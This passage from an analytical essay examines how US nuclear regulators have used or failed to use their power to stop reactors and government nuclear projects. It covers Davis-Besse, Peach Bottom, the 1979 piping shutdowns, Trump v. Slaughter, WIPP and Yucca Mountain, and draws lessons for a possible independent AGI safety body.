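The architect-engineering firm Stone & Webster had used the same method at four other reactors: FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. Between March 10 and 13, NRC staff reviewed the first new results for Beaver Valley at the firm's offices in Boston and found several pipes with stresses above the allowable limits. They had no new results for the other four. According to an NRC notice, until the companies had reanalyzed all the affected piping, the agency thought it prudent to assume that the error could have reduced the safety margins. On March 13, five days after the meeting, the NRC ordered all five reactors to shut down.

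The reactors had a combined capacity of 4,107 megawatts, and the Associated Press reported that customers would probably pay more for electricity while the utilities bought energy elsewhere. The president of a Maine company sent President Carter a telegram about the orders, and the NRC replied that the plants' piping analysis had not followed accepted engineering practice. In the NRC staff's best-case schedule, the first reactor would restart at the end of April and the last in late May or early June.

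This may not have been necessary, since large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States and one was unlikely during the few months of recalculation. But the companies had received their licenses partly because of calculations now known to be wrong, so the NRC put the burden of proof back on them, as if they were applying again, without trying to prove that any particular pipe would break. This is probably the clearest example of a nuclear regulator using its veto on a running plant because of uncertainty alone.

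The case is weaker evidence of the NRC's ability to find problems. The error was discovered only because Beaver Valley's owner had to redo its own work, and the NRC said in a later letter that it was troubled by how long the discovery had taken.

### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

Eight years later, the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had reportedly been sleeping in the control room. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency's regional office received the report on March 24, 1987. A week later, the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours and to keep Unit 2, which was already off for refueling, shut down.

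The order took effect immediately. Victor Stello, the NRC's top staff official, issued it, so the agency did not have to wait for a vote of the commissioners. An NRC meeting transcript records that investigators had confirmed the allegations and that the company had repeatedly failed to correct problems the NRC had already identified. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission noted the order's statement that the plant's managers knew or should have known what the operators were doing. No pipe had broken and no safety system had failed. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely.

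The plant stayed closed for more than two years. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that the order covered 33 operators who had slept or neglected their duties. In April 1989 the commissioners voted three to zero to let the plant restart under close inspection, with a list of technical tasks to finish before it reached full power. The company also had to pay a $1.25 million fine, the largest the NRC had ever proposed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*, a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators had once been asleep at the same time.

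A reactor operator sleeping on duty is an easy problem to understand, and once investigators had confirmed the story, nobody had to estimate a probability. The NRC could also set conditions for restarting the plant, which made it easier to keep it closed until the company had changed. The agency was not always this strict. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* contrasts the 1987 order with what it considers the NRC's much milder response to another case of napping in 2007, and finds no good reason for the difference.

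### The order that the NRC did not issue

In 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks in nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If such a crack runs far enough around a nozzle, the pressure inside the vessel can blow the nozzle out and let cooling water escape. On August 3, the NRC asked the owners of similar plants to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. A proper inspection required shutting down the reactor. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, wanted to wait until a refueling stop at the end of March 2002.

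GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by Congress's audit office, sets out the evidence the NRC had that autumn. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and three had the more dangerous kind of crack, which runs around the nozzle. A FirstEnergy manager admitted Davis-Besse probably had a leak too. The plant's technical specifications prohibited any leak of this type, so a confirmed leak would have been a clear reason to close it. But the NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown on that ground, and it could not get that proof without a shutdown, a problem GAO called a "Catch-22".

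The NRC's staff therefore drafted an order on the broader ground that the plant might be in a hazardous condition. They had no guidance for such a decision, so they borrowed the guidance for changes to a license, which listed five safety principles. In September, they concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of the five, and they later doubted that it met even that one. On November 21, the official in charge of reactor regulation told the commissioners he intended to order the plant to shut down by December 31. The NRC memo said that FirstEnergy had not given enough information to justify a delay.

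About a week later, the NRC asked FirstEnergy whether it could do anything to make the order unnecessary. The company offered to shut down by February 16, lower the reactor's temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, and assign an operator to start the emergency cooling by hand in an accident. One NRC official later dismissed these measures as "window dressing". The staff thought a dedicated operator would help, but after accepting the deal, the NRC learned that the operator would also have other duties. NIRS, an antinuclear group, points out that the staff had deliberated considerably longer over the order than over the compromise that replaced it.

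The NRC also relied on a risk estimate. It estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a cracked nozzle would cause a loss of cooling water, and a 1 in 370 chance that such an accident would damage the core, which together give about 1 in 18,500 per year. For the seven extra weeks of operation, the NRC arrived at about 1 in 200,000, although a seven-week share of the annual figure would be nearer 1 in 140,000. GAO's consultants found much larger problems. The NRC had not calculated the estimate's uncertainty, and it had left out the possibility that boric acid in the leaking water would corrode the vessel itself, a kind of corrosion that French plants had already dealt with. GAO also said that the estimate exceeded the risk the NRC normally accepted, a claim the NRC (2004) called "not factually correct".

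On March 7, 2002, after the plant had shut down, FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the vessel's lid. Acid had eaten through about six inches of steel over several years, leaving only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, and it had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. If it had broken and the emergency systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

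### Who was right about Davis-Besse

The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay largely to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy, and that it had come to demand absolute proof before closing a plant. In his reply for the commissioners, Meserve rejected both charges. He said the expert staff had agreed unanimously that the extra weeks were safe, and that the cracks turned out to be within the range they had predicted. Nobody at the NRC had known about the corrosion, so he considered it unfair to judge the decision by what came out later. He also denied that the staff needed absolute proof, since the draft order did not depend on a confirmed leak. He conceded that the staff should have documented their reasons earlier, as they gave FirstEnergy a written assessment only a year after the decision.

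Meserve has a point about the cracks, and the delay did not cause the cavity, because most of the corrosion had happened before the argument over the date began. But the staff had predicted how cracks would behave in a vessel whose condition they did not know, and they agreed to leave it uninspected for longer. An inspection in December would probably have found the hole several weeks earlier, when the same thin lining was all that kept the water in. GAO found nothing in the NRC's records that could confirm or refute what the inspector general said about the money, which is itself a serious failing in an agency whose decisions are supposed to be open to review.

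The NRC had also missed earlier warnings. Its resident inspectors had seen boric acid on the vessel lid and air monitors clogged with it, but they did not realize what these signs could mean and did not fully report them. The agency rated FirstEnergy a good performer and so inspected the plant less. The leak that did most of the damage was probably around 0.025 gallons a minute, while the NRC's limit for leaks of unknown origin was 1 gallon a minute. In all three cases, the decisive fact came from the company or from an outside allegation. A veto is much less useful if the regulator depends on the operator to report problems.

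GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance for shutdown decisions, and the NRC refused. The argument for refusing is that no checklist can anticipate every hazard, but the staff's reliance on a checklist meant for something else weakens that argument.

### Delay, cost and the NRC's reply

The nuclear industry usually complains that the NRC refuses permission too easily and takes too long to grant it. Companies had already complained about slow licensing under the AEC. A company waiting for a license has to pay its engineers and lenders for years before it can sell any electricity. Shutdowns are expensive too, as they were for customers of the five reactors ordered to stop operating in 1979. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, uses that episode in the blog post *without regard to economic and social* to attack an agency that is allowed to ignore the costs of its orders.

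Presidents and Congress have often taken the industry's side. In March 1981, President Reagan replaced the NRC's chairman, John Ahearne. According to Geiger, observers saw this as a reaction to slow licensing after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. In 2019, Congress changed the NRC's fees, set performance measures for it and told it to develop a licensing system suited to new types of reactor. In 2024, Congress directed the NRC to help bring civilian nuclear technology into use while still protecting the public.

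The complaint that the NRC causes delays has had political force, but that does not show how much of the delay was the NRC's fault. The United States now has less than a tenth as many commercial reactors as the AEC projected in 1974 for the end of the century. Licensing probably contributed to the shortfall, but so did slower growth in electricity demand, high interest rates and construction problems. Much of the time the five reactors spent offline in 1979 went into redoing the faulty analysis. This took more than 200 computer runs, and Stone & Webster's engineers had to check each one before the utilities and the NRC could review it.

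The NRC replies that it may look for cheaper and faster ways to regulate, but only after it is satisfied that a plant is safe. This rule is sound, but Davis-Besse shows how hard it is to apply when the agency is certain about the cost and unsure about safety. Separating the NRC from the promoters of nuclear power in 1974 did not remove the pressure to regulate faster and more cheaply. That pressure now comes from the companies the NRC regulates, Congress and presidents. Presidents can choose a new chairman when they want faster decisions, and since 2025 they have gone considerably further.

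## Presidential control of regulators after Trump v. Slaughter

In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the NRC who had chaired it under President Biden. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. Hanson said Trump had dismissed him without cause and contrary to that law. Trump removed dozens of officials from independent commissions in his second term. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), his administration argued that such limits on removal were unconstitutional and that he could dismiss commissioners at will.

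The White House had also taken more control of the NRC's rules. For decades, presidents have used the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, to review important rules that ordinary executive agencies propose. Justice Neil Gorsuch notes in his concurring opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that a 2025 executive order extended this review to many independent agencies. The NRC was one of them. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. A commissioner could still vote against a new rule he thought was unsafe, but after June he had reason to worry about his job.

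### The precedent of 1935

For 90 years, laws like the NRC's rested on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), two years into a seven-year term because Roosevelt wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal. He cited none of the three grounds for removal in the FTC's statute, the same three that later appeared in the NRC's. Humphrey died soon afterward, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In 1935, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate.

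In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, it held that Congress could protect FTC commissioners from being fired without cause. The Court reasoned that the commission did "quasi-legislative" work when it filled in the details of a general law and "quasi-judicial" work when it decided cases. Congress then created many more agencies on this pattern, including the NRC. An NRC commissioner could therefore vote against a license for a project the president favored and still serve out his term.

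For-cause protection did not turn commissions into panels of neutral experts. Humphrey was a former congressman with close ties to the lumber industry, and Gorsuch suggests he got the job mostly through party loyalty. Presidents also chose replacements when members' terms ended, but a president who disliked a commission's decision usually had to persuade its members or wait until then.

### The ruling of June 29, 2026

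In March 2025, Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district court, following *Humphrey's*, ordered the government to let her return. The Supreme Court voted six to three to reverse that decision and overrule *Humphrey's*.

Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single president. He argued that a president needs subordinates to carry out the laws and can answer for their work only if he can dismiss them. The First Congress debated the question in 1789 and, in Roberts's reading, concluded that the president had this power. The FTC writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court. Roberts held that all of this is executive power,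 regardless of how the Court had described it in 1935. He also doubted that independent agencies are free of politics, because an agency protected from the president tends to depend more on Congress.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution does not mention a general power of removal, and that Congress and presidents had agreed since 1887 that some commissions should have protection from removal. She named five other agencies the ruling was likely to affect: the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the Chemical Safety Board, the Merit Systems Protection Board and the NRC.

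The majority decided only the FTC's case. But the NRC also writes binding rules, decides contested license applications and penalizes companies, so it is hard to see how its commissioners could keep their protection from being fired without cause. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the president can now probably fire the members of dozens of commissions at will.

Companies still need a license from the NRC to run a reactor, and the NRC can still refuse one. When the Court has struck down removal protections in the past, it has left the rest of the statute in force, but the president can probably now replace the commissioners who make licensing decisions. Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but was uneasy that presidents now have broad powers that Congress may have given these agencies only because it thought presidents would not control them.

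### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, could stay in office while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had accused her of mortgage fraud. The Court held that he had not given her the notice and chance to respond that the law required, and that Congress may protect Federal Reserve governors from dismissal without cause.

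Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, relied on history. When Congress created the First Bank of the United States in 1791, it put it under directors the president did not control. Alexander Hamilton had warned that a mere suspicion of political manipulation could ruin the bank's credit. Roberts regarded the Federal Reserve as that bank's modern successor. He described an even earlier bank, founded during the Revolutionary War, as a way for Congress to "tie its own hands" after it had printed too much money.

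Supporters of an independent safety body could make a similar argument, since a government racing to build something dangerous may also want to bind itself in advance. But the exception is narrow, and the Supreme Court said it was not suggesting that Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) predicts that the justices will look for founding-era precedents when other agencies ask for similar treatment. Regulators of reactors or AI have no obvious predecessor from that period.

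Sotomayor asked why the principle should apply only to monetary policy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter* and dissented in *Cook*, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions. A later Court could widen or abolish the exception, so it would be a weak legal basis for a safety body's independence.

### Would a safety veto be executive power?

*Slaughter* was about an agency that regulates businesses, while an AGI safety body would have to regulate part of the government. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties". A lawyer for the safety body could argue that refusing permission to a government laboratory does not affect a private party.

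This argument would probably fail. Roberts's main concern was the president's control of his own branch, and a body that could forbid the president's subordinates to run a program would interfere with that control more directly than the FTC did. If contractors ran the project, as they run the weapons plants, the body would also be regulating private parties. Even the dissenters might hesitate if the project were military. Sotomayor wrote that *Humphrey's* would not stop the Court from intervening if Congress kept the president from doing his constitutional work in areas like war or foreign affairs. Congress could probably still give a safety body the power to stop such a project, at least outside the military, but the president could dismiss its members.

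An advisory body has a better chance of keeping its removal protection. The Supreme Court said that an agency exercising "no part of the executive power" need not fall under the removal rule, and that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions. Roberts also cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which distinguished the power to sue from the power to investigate and inform. But he did not define the limits of this exception, and he described investigative powers like the FTC's as "quintessentially executive". Sotomayor's list of threatened agencies includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join the part of the opinion containing the *Buckley* distinction and the reservation for the Federal Reserve.

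The answer may depend on whom the body serves. A body that investigates for Congress fits Roberts's description fairly well. The Safety Board is a harder case because it advises the Secretary of Energy, an executive official. A court might see its subpoena and reporting powers as executive, or as tools the Board needs to give advice.

The Court also left open how its ruling applies to "inferior officers", officials who work under someone the president appoints. Earlier rulings let Congress limit the removal of some of them. A safety official inside a department might therefore keep some protection from removal, but the president could dismiss the official's boss and appoint someone who would overrule the official's safety decisions.

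A safety body's members are therefore more likely to keep their protection from removal if the body has little power. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a body that can stop a government project and whose members cannot be removed for doing so.

### What Congress can still require

A commissioner without for-cause protection must still follow the law, including the "adequate protection" standard. If a president dismissed commissioners who refused a license and replaced them with others willing to grant it, opponents could ask a federal court to set the license aside for lack of evidence. But courts usually defer to an agency's technical judgment, as the Supreme Court did in the Fermi reactor case. And if the project were secret, perhaps nobody outside it would have the knowledge or the legal right to sue.

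Fixed terms now protect regulators much less than they did. In *Cook*, Roberts explained that without protection from removal, a term only limits how long an official can stay in office. An official without that protection also can't expect a court to keep her in office during a lawsuit, since she would have to show that her dismissal was probably illegal. Sotomayor points out that a president can also defeat a rule requiring members from both parties by firing everyone from the other party. The FTC had two commissioners left when the Court ruled.

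The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use voting rules instead, such as a quorum or a supermajority. For example, if the president's party could hold at most three seats on a five-member board, and the board needed four votes to permit an activity, at least one member from outside that party would have to agree.

Much would depend on how the law counts the votes. If it required four-fifths of the sitting members, the president could dismiss his two opponents and let the other three approve the project. If it required four votes regardless of vacancies, the same dismissals would leave the board unable to approve anything until the Senate confirmed a replacement. The president could still nominate someone from outside his party who agreed with him, so the rule would work only if the Senate were willing to reject that person.

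The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can make an agency slow or unable to act. For a licensing body, this is partly an advantage, because the work has to wait until the body acts. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies, but a special voting rule for a president's most important project might still face a legal challenge.

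Congress could also require a safety body to send its findings to committees in both houses when it sends them to the president, so that the president could not hide a warning by dismissing the members. It might also require the president to explain each dismissal. The ruling does not settle whether Congress can do this, though a duty to explain would interfere with the president's power much less than a ban on dismissal.

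The body's engineers may also need protection from dismissal, because if they fear for their jobs, they may not tell the commission about the problems it is supposed to stop. Gorsuch notes that the government has moved to exempt "tens of thousands" of additional positions, including some in independent agencies, from the civil service rules that make it hard to dismiss staff.

### Why Congress cannot hold the veto itself

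If the president can dismiss any executive official who holds a veto, Congress might prefer to keep the veto for itself, but the Supreme Court ruled out such vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. A law could not, for example, bar the government from starting an AGI training run until a congressional committee approves. In *Chadha*, the House of Representatives had overruled the attorney general's decision to let an immigrant, Jagdish Chadha, stay in the country. The Court held that Congress could take this kind of action only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. Congress had written nearly 300 of these "legislative vetoes" into law over about 50 years.

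Congress cannot get around this by giving the veto to an official it controls. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court struck down a law that let the head of Congress's audit office, GAO, determine budget cuts that the president had to carry out. The Court held that he could not execute the law because Congress could remove him. GAO could investigate an AGI project, as it investigated Davis-Besse, but Congress could not authorize it to forbid a training run.

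Congress could ban an activity by law, or require the project to notify it and wait a set number of days before each major step. But if Congress disliked what it learned during the wait, it would need a new law to stop the work, and the president could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Gorsuch describes a similar problem with the powers Congress has given to agencies. Congress needed only a simple majority to grant them but may need a veto-proof majority to take them back.

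A safety law for a state AGI project would therefore be much easier to pass before the project began, while the president still needed Congress to authorize and pay for it. Afterward, Congress's best remaining tool would probably be its control over funding, since the project would need new money and either house can refuse to pass a spending bill. Withholding money would be a blunt way to stop a single experiment, though, and a president might find funds elsewhere in the budget.

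### The NRC rewrites its rules

The NRC has carried out much of Executive Order 14300. Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the agency, say in a letter of September 18, 2026, posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), that the work covers 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. The NRC has also reorganized itself and changed its programs for reactor oversight and security.

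Murray and Kaptur are most worried about a radiation rule the NRC proposed in July 2026. Companies must currently keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit. The NRC wants to replace this duty with fixed thresholds. The proposal would also allow workers' doses to be averaged over several years and let companies request higher public dose limits in some circumstances. Fixed thresholds are a reasonable idea, since a duty to keep reducing doses has no clear end. But averaging could allow a worker to receive a larger dose in a single year, and Murray and Kaptur want to see the scientific basis for the change.

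Some of their 17 requests would help outsiders judge whether the NRC still makes its own decisions. They ask for the staff's formal objections, letters from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards and the commissioners' vote sheets. They also ask whether the agency has postponed inspections or license reviews to make time for the rewriting, and what results would lead it to restore a rule it had removed. They gave the NRC 15 days to reply, but as members of the minority party they could not force an answer on their own.

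The letter is good evidence of how much the NRC is changing, but it does not show that reactors have become less safe. Some of the old rules may well have been unnecessary, and Murray and Kaptur say they support efficient regulation. But changing so many rules at once makes it harder to tell which change caused a problem, and the effects may take years to appear, as the corrosion at Davis-Besse did.

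### Going around the NRC

A president who can dismiss NRC commissioners may still have reason to avoid the agency, because their replacements would have to hold hearings, find that a reactor was safe enough and defend that finding in court. The government avoids all of these steps if DOE or the Defense Department can authorize the reactor instead.

In August 2025, DOE agreed to work on 11 projects from private companies, which normally need an NRC license to run a reactor. DOE wants these reactors built and also decides whether they are safe, much as the AEC did with the Fermi plant. The president told the NRC to leave risks that DOE has already addressed out of its later review, so that review may miss DOE's mistakes.

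Testing reactors this way can still be sensible. A small reactor at a remote government site could supply the kind of prototype evidence the Safeguards Committee lacked for the Fermi reactor. But the NRC needs to be free to examine the results for itself, including any that DOE considers settled.

### Elected control and unwelcome findings

A serious argument for presidential control is that voters can remove a president who makes bad decisions, but not a commissioner. Roberts wrote that when officials share power without a clear chain of command, nobody can tell whom to blame. If a regulator holds up useful power plants for weak reasons, someone elected should be able to change that. Congress has also asked for faster licensing. A board that could block a government program forever, without any elected official being able to overrule it, would have a great deal of power and little responsibility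 for the consequences.

Hanson and others who defend independent commissions worry about what happens when a regulator has to make a decision the president dislikes. Sotomayor argued that stability and impartial judgment matter as well as accountability. She also argued that presidents had some control under the old system, because they could choose the chairman, influence the budget and remove a commissioner who neglected her duties. She cited a brief by former FTC chairs from both parties that described other ways a president could influence the commission.

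Elections are a weak check on presidential decisions that affect the risk of rare disasters. A president who relaxes safety rules gets faster projects now, while an accident may happen under a successor or not at all. If the project is secret, voters may not know that the rules were relaxed.

Elected officials should decide how much risk the country accepts, but whether a particular reactor or AI system meets that standard is a question of fact, and regulators need to be able to give an answer the president does not want. For-cause removal protection helped them do that, but it also protected commissioners when they were making policy. Congress could now try to separate policy from fact-finding by writing the safety standard into law and requiring the regulator to publish its findings before a project goes ahead. The president could still dismiss the regulator, but would have more trouble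 hiding the reason.

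## Outside licensing of government nuclear sites

The Atomic Energy Act exempts DOE from licensing, but Congress has made several exceptions, mostly for nuclear waste. As a result, DOE has sometimes needed another agency's permission before it could proceed. Congress has made no exception for the plants that build warheads.

### The repository in New Mexico

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) lies 2,150 feet underground in an ancient salt bed near Carlsbad, New Mexico. The salt creeps slowly, and DOE expects it to close around the waste containers and seal them in. Congress authorized the project in 1980 to demonstrate that the country could safely dispose of waste from its weapons program. Most of this waste is tools, rags, protective clothing and sludge contaminated with plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium.

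By 1992, DOE had run tests without radioactive material for several years and wanted to bring in small amounts of waste for experiments. It no longer had the authority to begin them, according to *The waste isolation pilot plant*, a paper on the new rules. In the *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Land Withdrawal Act* (1992), the U.S. Congress barred DOE from burying waste for disposal until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certified that the site would comply with its disposal rules. Those rules protect people and groundwater and limit how much radioactive material may escape.

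The original act covered the experiments too. Before DOE could bring in any waste for them, EPA had to approve a plan for the experiments and a plan for removing the waste afterward. Mine safety officials had to agree that the underground rooms would stay stable, and the NRC had to certify the shipping containers. The experimental waste could fill no more than half of one percent of the repository. If EPA had not certified the site within ten years of the first delivery, DOE would have had to remove the waste, close the site and return the land to the Interior Department. EPA could extend this deadline only once, by up to two years.

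A government that has already put something dangerous in place usually has the advantage in an argument about safety, because leaving it there is the cheapest choice. The Fermi reactor's owners had a similar advantage after spending millions of dollars on their plant. Congress took much of that advantage away from DOE by making removal the default, so DOE could not win by starting early and waiting for EPA to give up.

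Congress amended the act in 1996, and DOE sent no waste until EPA had certified the site. DOE applied in October 1996. According to EPA's *WIPP Certification and Recertification*, the agency asked for more information, held hearings in New Mexico in two different years and took public comments during two 120-day periods. It certified the site on May 18, 1998. The first shipment arrived on March 26, 1999 (EPA 2006), more than six years after Congress passed the act. DOE took four years of that time to apply, and EPA's review took about 19 months.

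### What EPA approved

EPA's certification decision, *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification* (1998), attached four conditions. DOE had proposed four designs for the barriers that would seal each group of storage rooms, without choosing one. EPA chose the strongest and required its concrete to be mixed with brine instead of fresh water, which would better match the assumptions in DOE's own safety analysis. EPA also wanted an earlier schedule for the markers and archives meant to warn future societies about the waste. DOE had said it might not settle some of those details until 100 years after closure.

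The other two conditions probably mattered more in practice. When EPA proposed its decision, only Los Alamos National Laboratory had shown that it could measure and track what was in its waste, so EPA allowed DOE to bury only certain older debris from Los Alamos. Although EPA had approved the repository, DOE needed separate approval for waste from any other site, which EPA would give only after an inspection and a chance for the public to comment.

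EPA also kept the power to intervene later. DOE must report any release of radioactive material and any significant change at the site, and EPA can ask for more information at any time. EPA can modify or revoke the certification only by making a new rule, which takes time, but the EPA administrator can suspend it at once if there is a threat to public health. Under the 1992 act, if DOE broke an environmental law at the site and did not produce an adequate plan to fix the problem, it would have to retrieve as much of the buried waste as practicable and close WIPP.

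On paper, this is a real veto over part of a government weapons program, including the power to halt work already started. But WIPP was a fairly easy case for a veto, because DOE already stored much of the waste at federal sites in several states and a delay meant leaving it there longer. A president who believed he was in a race with another country would find a 19-month delay much harder to accept.

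EPA is separate from DOE, but the EPA administrator and the Secretary of Energy both work for the president, who could have replaced an administrator who refused to certify the site. The replacement would still have had to apply published criteria, answer public comments and defend the decision in court. Opponents of the actual certification had until July 17, 1998, to challenge it in court.

### Renewals every five years, or later

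Congress required DOE to show every five years that WIPP still complied with the rules. EPA has renewed the certification four times, in 2006, 2010, 2017 and 2022, and has never refused. The renewals alone don't show whether the site is sound or EPA is unwilling to reject a repository that already holds waste.

The renewals are weaker than the first certification. The 1992 act gave EPA six months to decide after DOE submitted its documents, but EPA starts counting only when it declares the application complete. The last two renewals each took more than three years from the date DOE applied. The renewal clause does not require DOE to stop burying waste while EPA decides. It also bars courts from reviewing EPA's decision, so opponents have little chance of getting what they see as a mistake corrected.

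In May 2023, DOE asked EPA to count the five years from the day EPA last declared an application complete. EPA agreed that August, which gave DOE up to two years and eight months more. DOE had submitted its last application in March 2019 and now had until November 26, 2026, to submit the next, a gap of more than seven and a half years. EPA said the extra time would allow more scientific work and more discussion with the public. EPA may well be right about that, but an operator and its regulator agreed between themselves to loosen a schedule that Congress wrote to keep the operator under review.

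### Yucca Mountain and the applicant who changed its mind

DOE also needed a license from the NRC for its planned repository for spent reactor fuel at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, DOE could not build the repository without the NRC's permission and had to prove its case much as a power company would.

DOE applied in June 2008. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Aiken County* (2013), the NRC had three years to approve or reject the application. Midpage's *In Re: Aiken County*, a case summary, adds that the NRC could take one more year if it explained the delay in writing. In March 2010, before the NRC had decided, DOE asked to withdraw the application. The American College of Environmental Lawyers (2013) attributes the request to a direct order from President Obama.

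An NRC licensing board refused to let DOE withdraw its application. The commissioners reviewed the refusal and split two to two, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman. But they agreed unanimously to suspend the proceeding because of the budget, and told the board to preserve its records. The NRC had stopped working on the application in October 2010.

South Carolina, Washington State and others sued to make the NRC finish the licensing process. Washington is home to the Hanford site, which made nearly two-thirds of the plutonium for the country's nuclear weapons and still has 56 million gallons of radioactive waste. In 2011, a federal appeals court indicated that it would probably have to order the NRC to act. In August 2012, it put the case on hold to see whether Congress would end the process or pay for more of it, but Congress did neither.

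In *In re Aiken County* (2013), the D.C. Circuit ordered the NRC to resume the review, in a two-to-one decision written by Judge Brett Kavanaugh. The American Nuclear Society's magazine reported that the NRC still had $11.1 million for Yucca Mountain. That money was important to the ruling because the NRC could hardly have obeyed the order without it.

The NRC kept its legal veto over the Yucca Mountain waste repository, since DOE never gained the right to build without a license. But the NRC did not get to use its own judgment. The president wanted to drop the project, and Congress would neither fund the review properly nor cancel it. By the time the court ruled, the NRC was two years past its deadline and still had not decided whether the site was safe. The court could make the agency spend its remaining money on the review but had no power to provide more.

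Cutting a licensing body's budget delays the project, just as leaving its seats empty does. A president who wants the project therefore has a reason to fund the review. Yucca Mountain is only a partial exception, because the president wanted that project to stop.

Once the regulator grants the license, the president no longer needs its approval and could cut the money for inspections without delaying the project. Congress could also respond to a slow, underfunded review by exempting the project from licensing. An AGI safety body would be better protected if the law gave it several years of funding in advance and tied the project's money to that funding, so that nobody could cut one without cutting the other.

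### The attempt to end DOE's self-regulation

WIPP and Yucca Mountain were single sites with their own laws. In the mid-1990s, some officials wanted to put nearly all of DOE's nuclear work under outside regulators, and in January 1995 DOE set up an advisory committee to study the idea. The committee's review excluded operations under the executive order that covers the Navy's reactors, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1995). The committee therefore did not examine the most powerful safety authority inside the government's program.

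The committee's final report, *Improving the regulation of safety at DOE nuclear facilities* (1995), recommended that outside agencies regulate essentially all aspects of safety at DOE's nuclear facilities now that the Cold War was over. It also recommended using existing agencies instead of creating a new one, and keeping a strong safety organization within DOE. Secretary of Energy Hazel O'Leary received the report in January 1996, according to a Department of Energy (1996) letter to the chairman of the Safety Board.

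A DOE task force then studied how to carry out the recommendation. GAO reported that the task force expected outside regulation to improve safety, remove the conflict of interest and make the department more credible. The task force also noted that the change would bring DOE into line with normal practice in the United States and abroad. DOE had now received much the same advice twice from groups it had set up, but it began with an experiment rather than asking Congress to change the law for all its facilities.

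In June 1997, Secretary Federico Peña and the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, agreed on a pilot program of "simulated regulation". NRC staff would visit DOE facilities and work out how the NRC would regulate them, but would have no power over them. The NRC (1997) planned six to ten of these tests over two years. It proposed to start with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, a radiochemical center at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and a spent fuel facility in Idaho.

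Jackson's staff had completed three tests when they briefed the commissioners in March 1999, at Berkeley, Oak Ridge and a basin at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina that stores used reactor fuel from elsewhere. The NRC (1998) schedule from the previous autumn had also included a fourth test, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State.

None of these sites was a reactor or a weapons plant. GAO's *Department of Energy* accepted that the pilot would be useful, but warned that it would not reflect the size and complexity of DOE's facilities and so would leave many important questions about outside regulation unanswered. The report also found that both the NRC and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, doubted DOE's commitment to the idea.

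In July 1999, Greta Dicus, who had followed Jackson as NRC chairman, told a House subcommittee that the NRC's report differed "considerably" from the conclusions DOE had drawn from the same three sites (Dicus 1999, in *Hearing on Oversight of the Department of Energy*). According to a summary by the Los Alamos Study Group, later GAO testimony found the Energy Secretary unwilling to accept outside regulation despite evidence that DOE's own regulation had been weak. The Study Group is a critic of the weapons program, but no one disputes that DOE still regulates itself.

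### Why DOE's safety advisers sided with DOE

Like DOE, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1998) opposed outside regulation of the weapons sites. Congress had asked the Board what its role should be if outsiders regulated them. The Board replied that Congress had been right in 1988 to keep responsibility for nuclear safety with the Secretary of Energy and to make the Board an adviser rather than a regulator. It considered possible harm to national security the most serious problem with outside regulation, and it said that regulation often causes delay.

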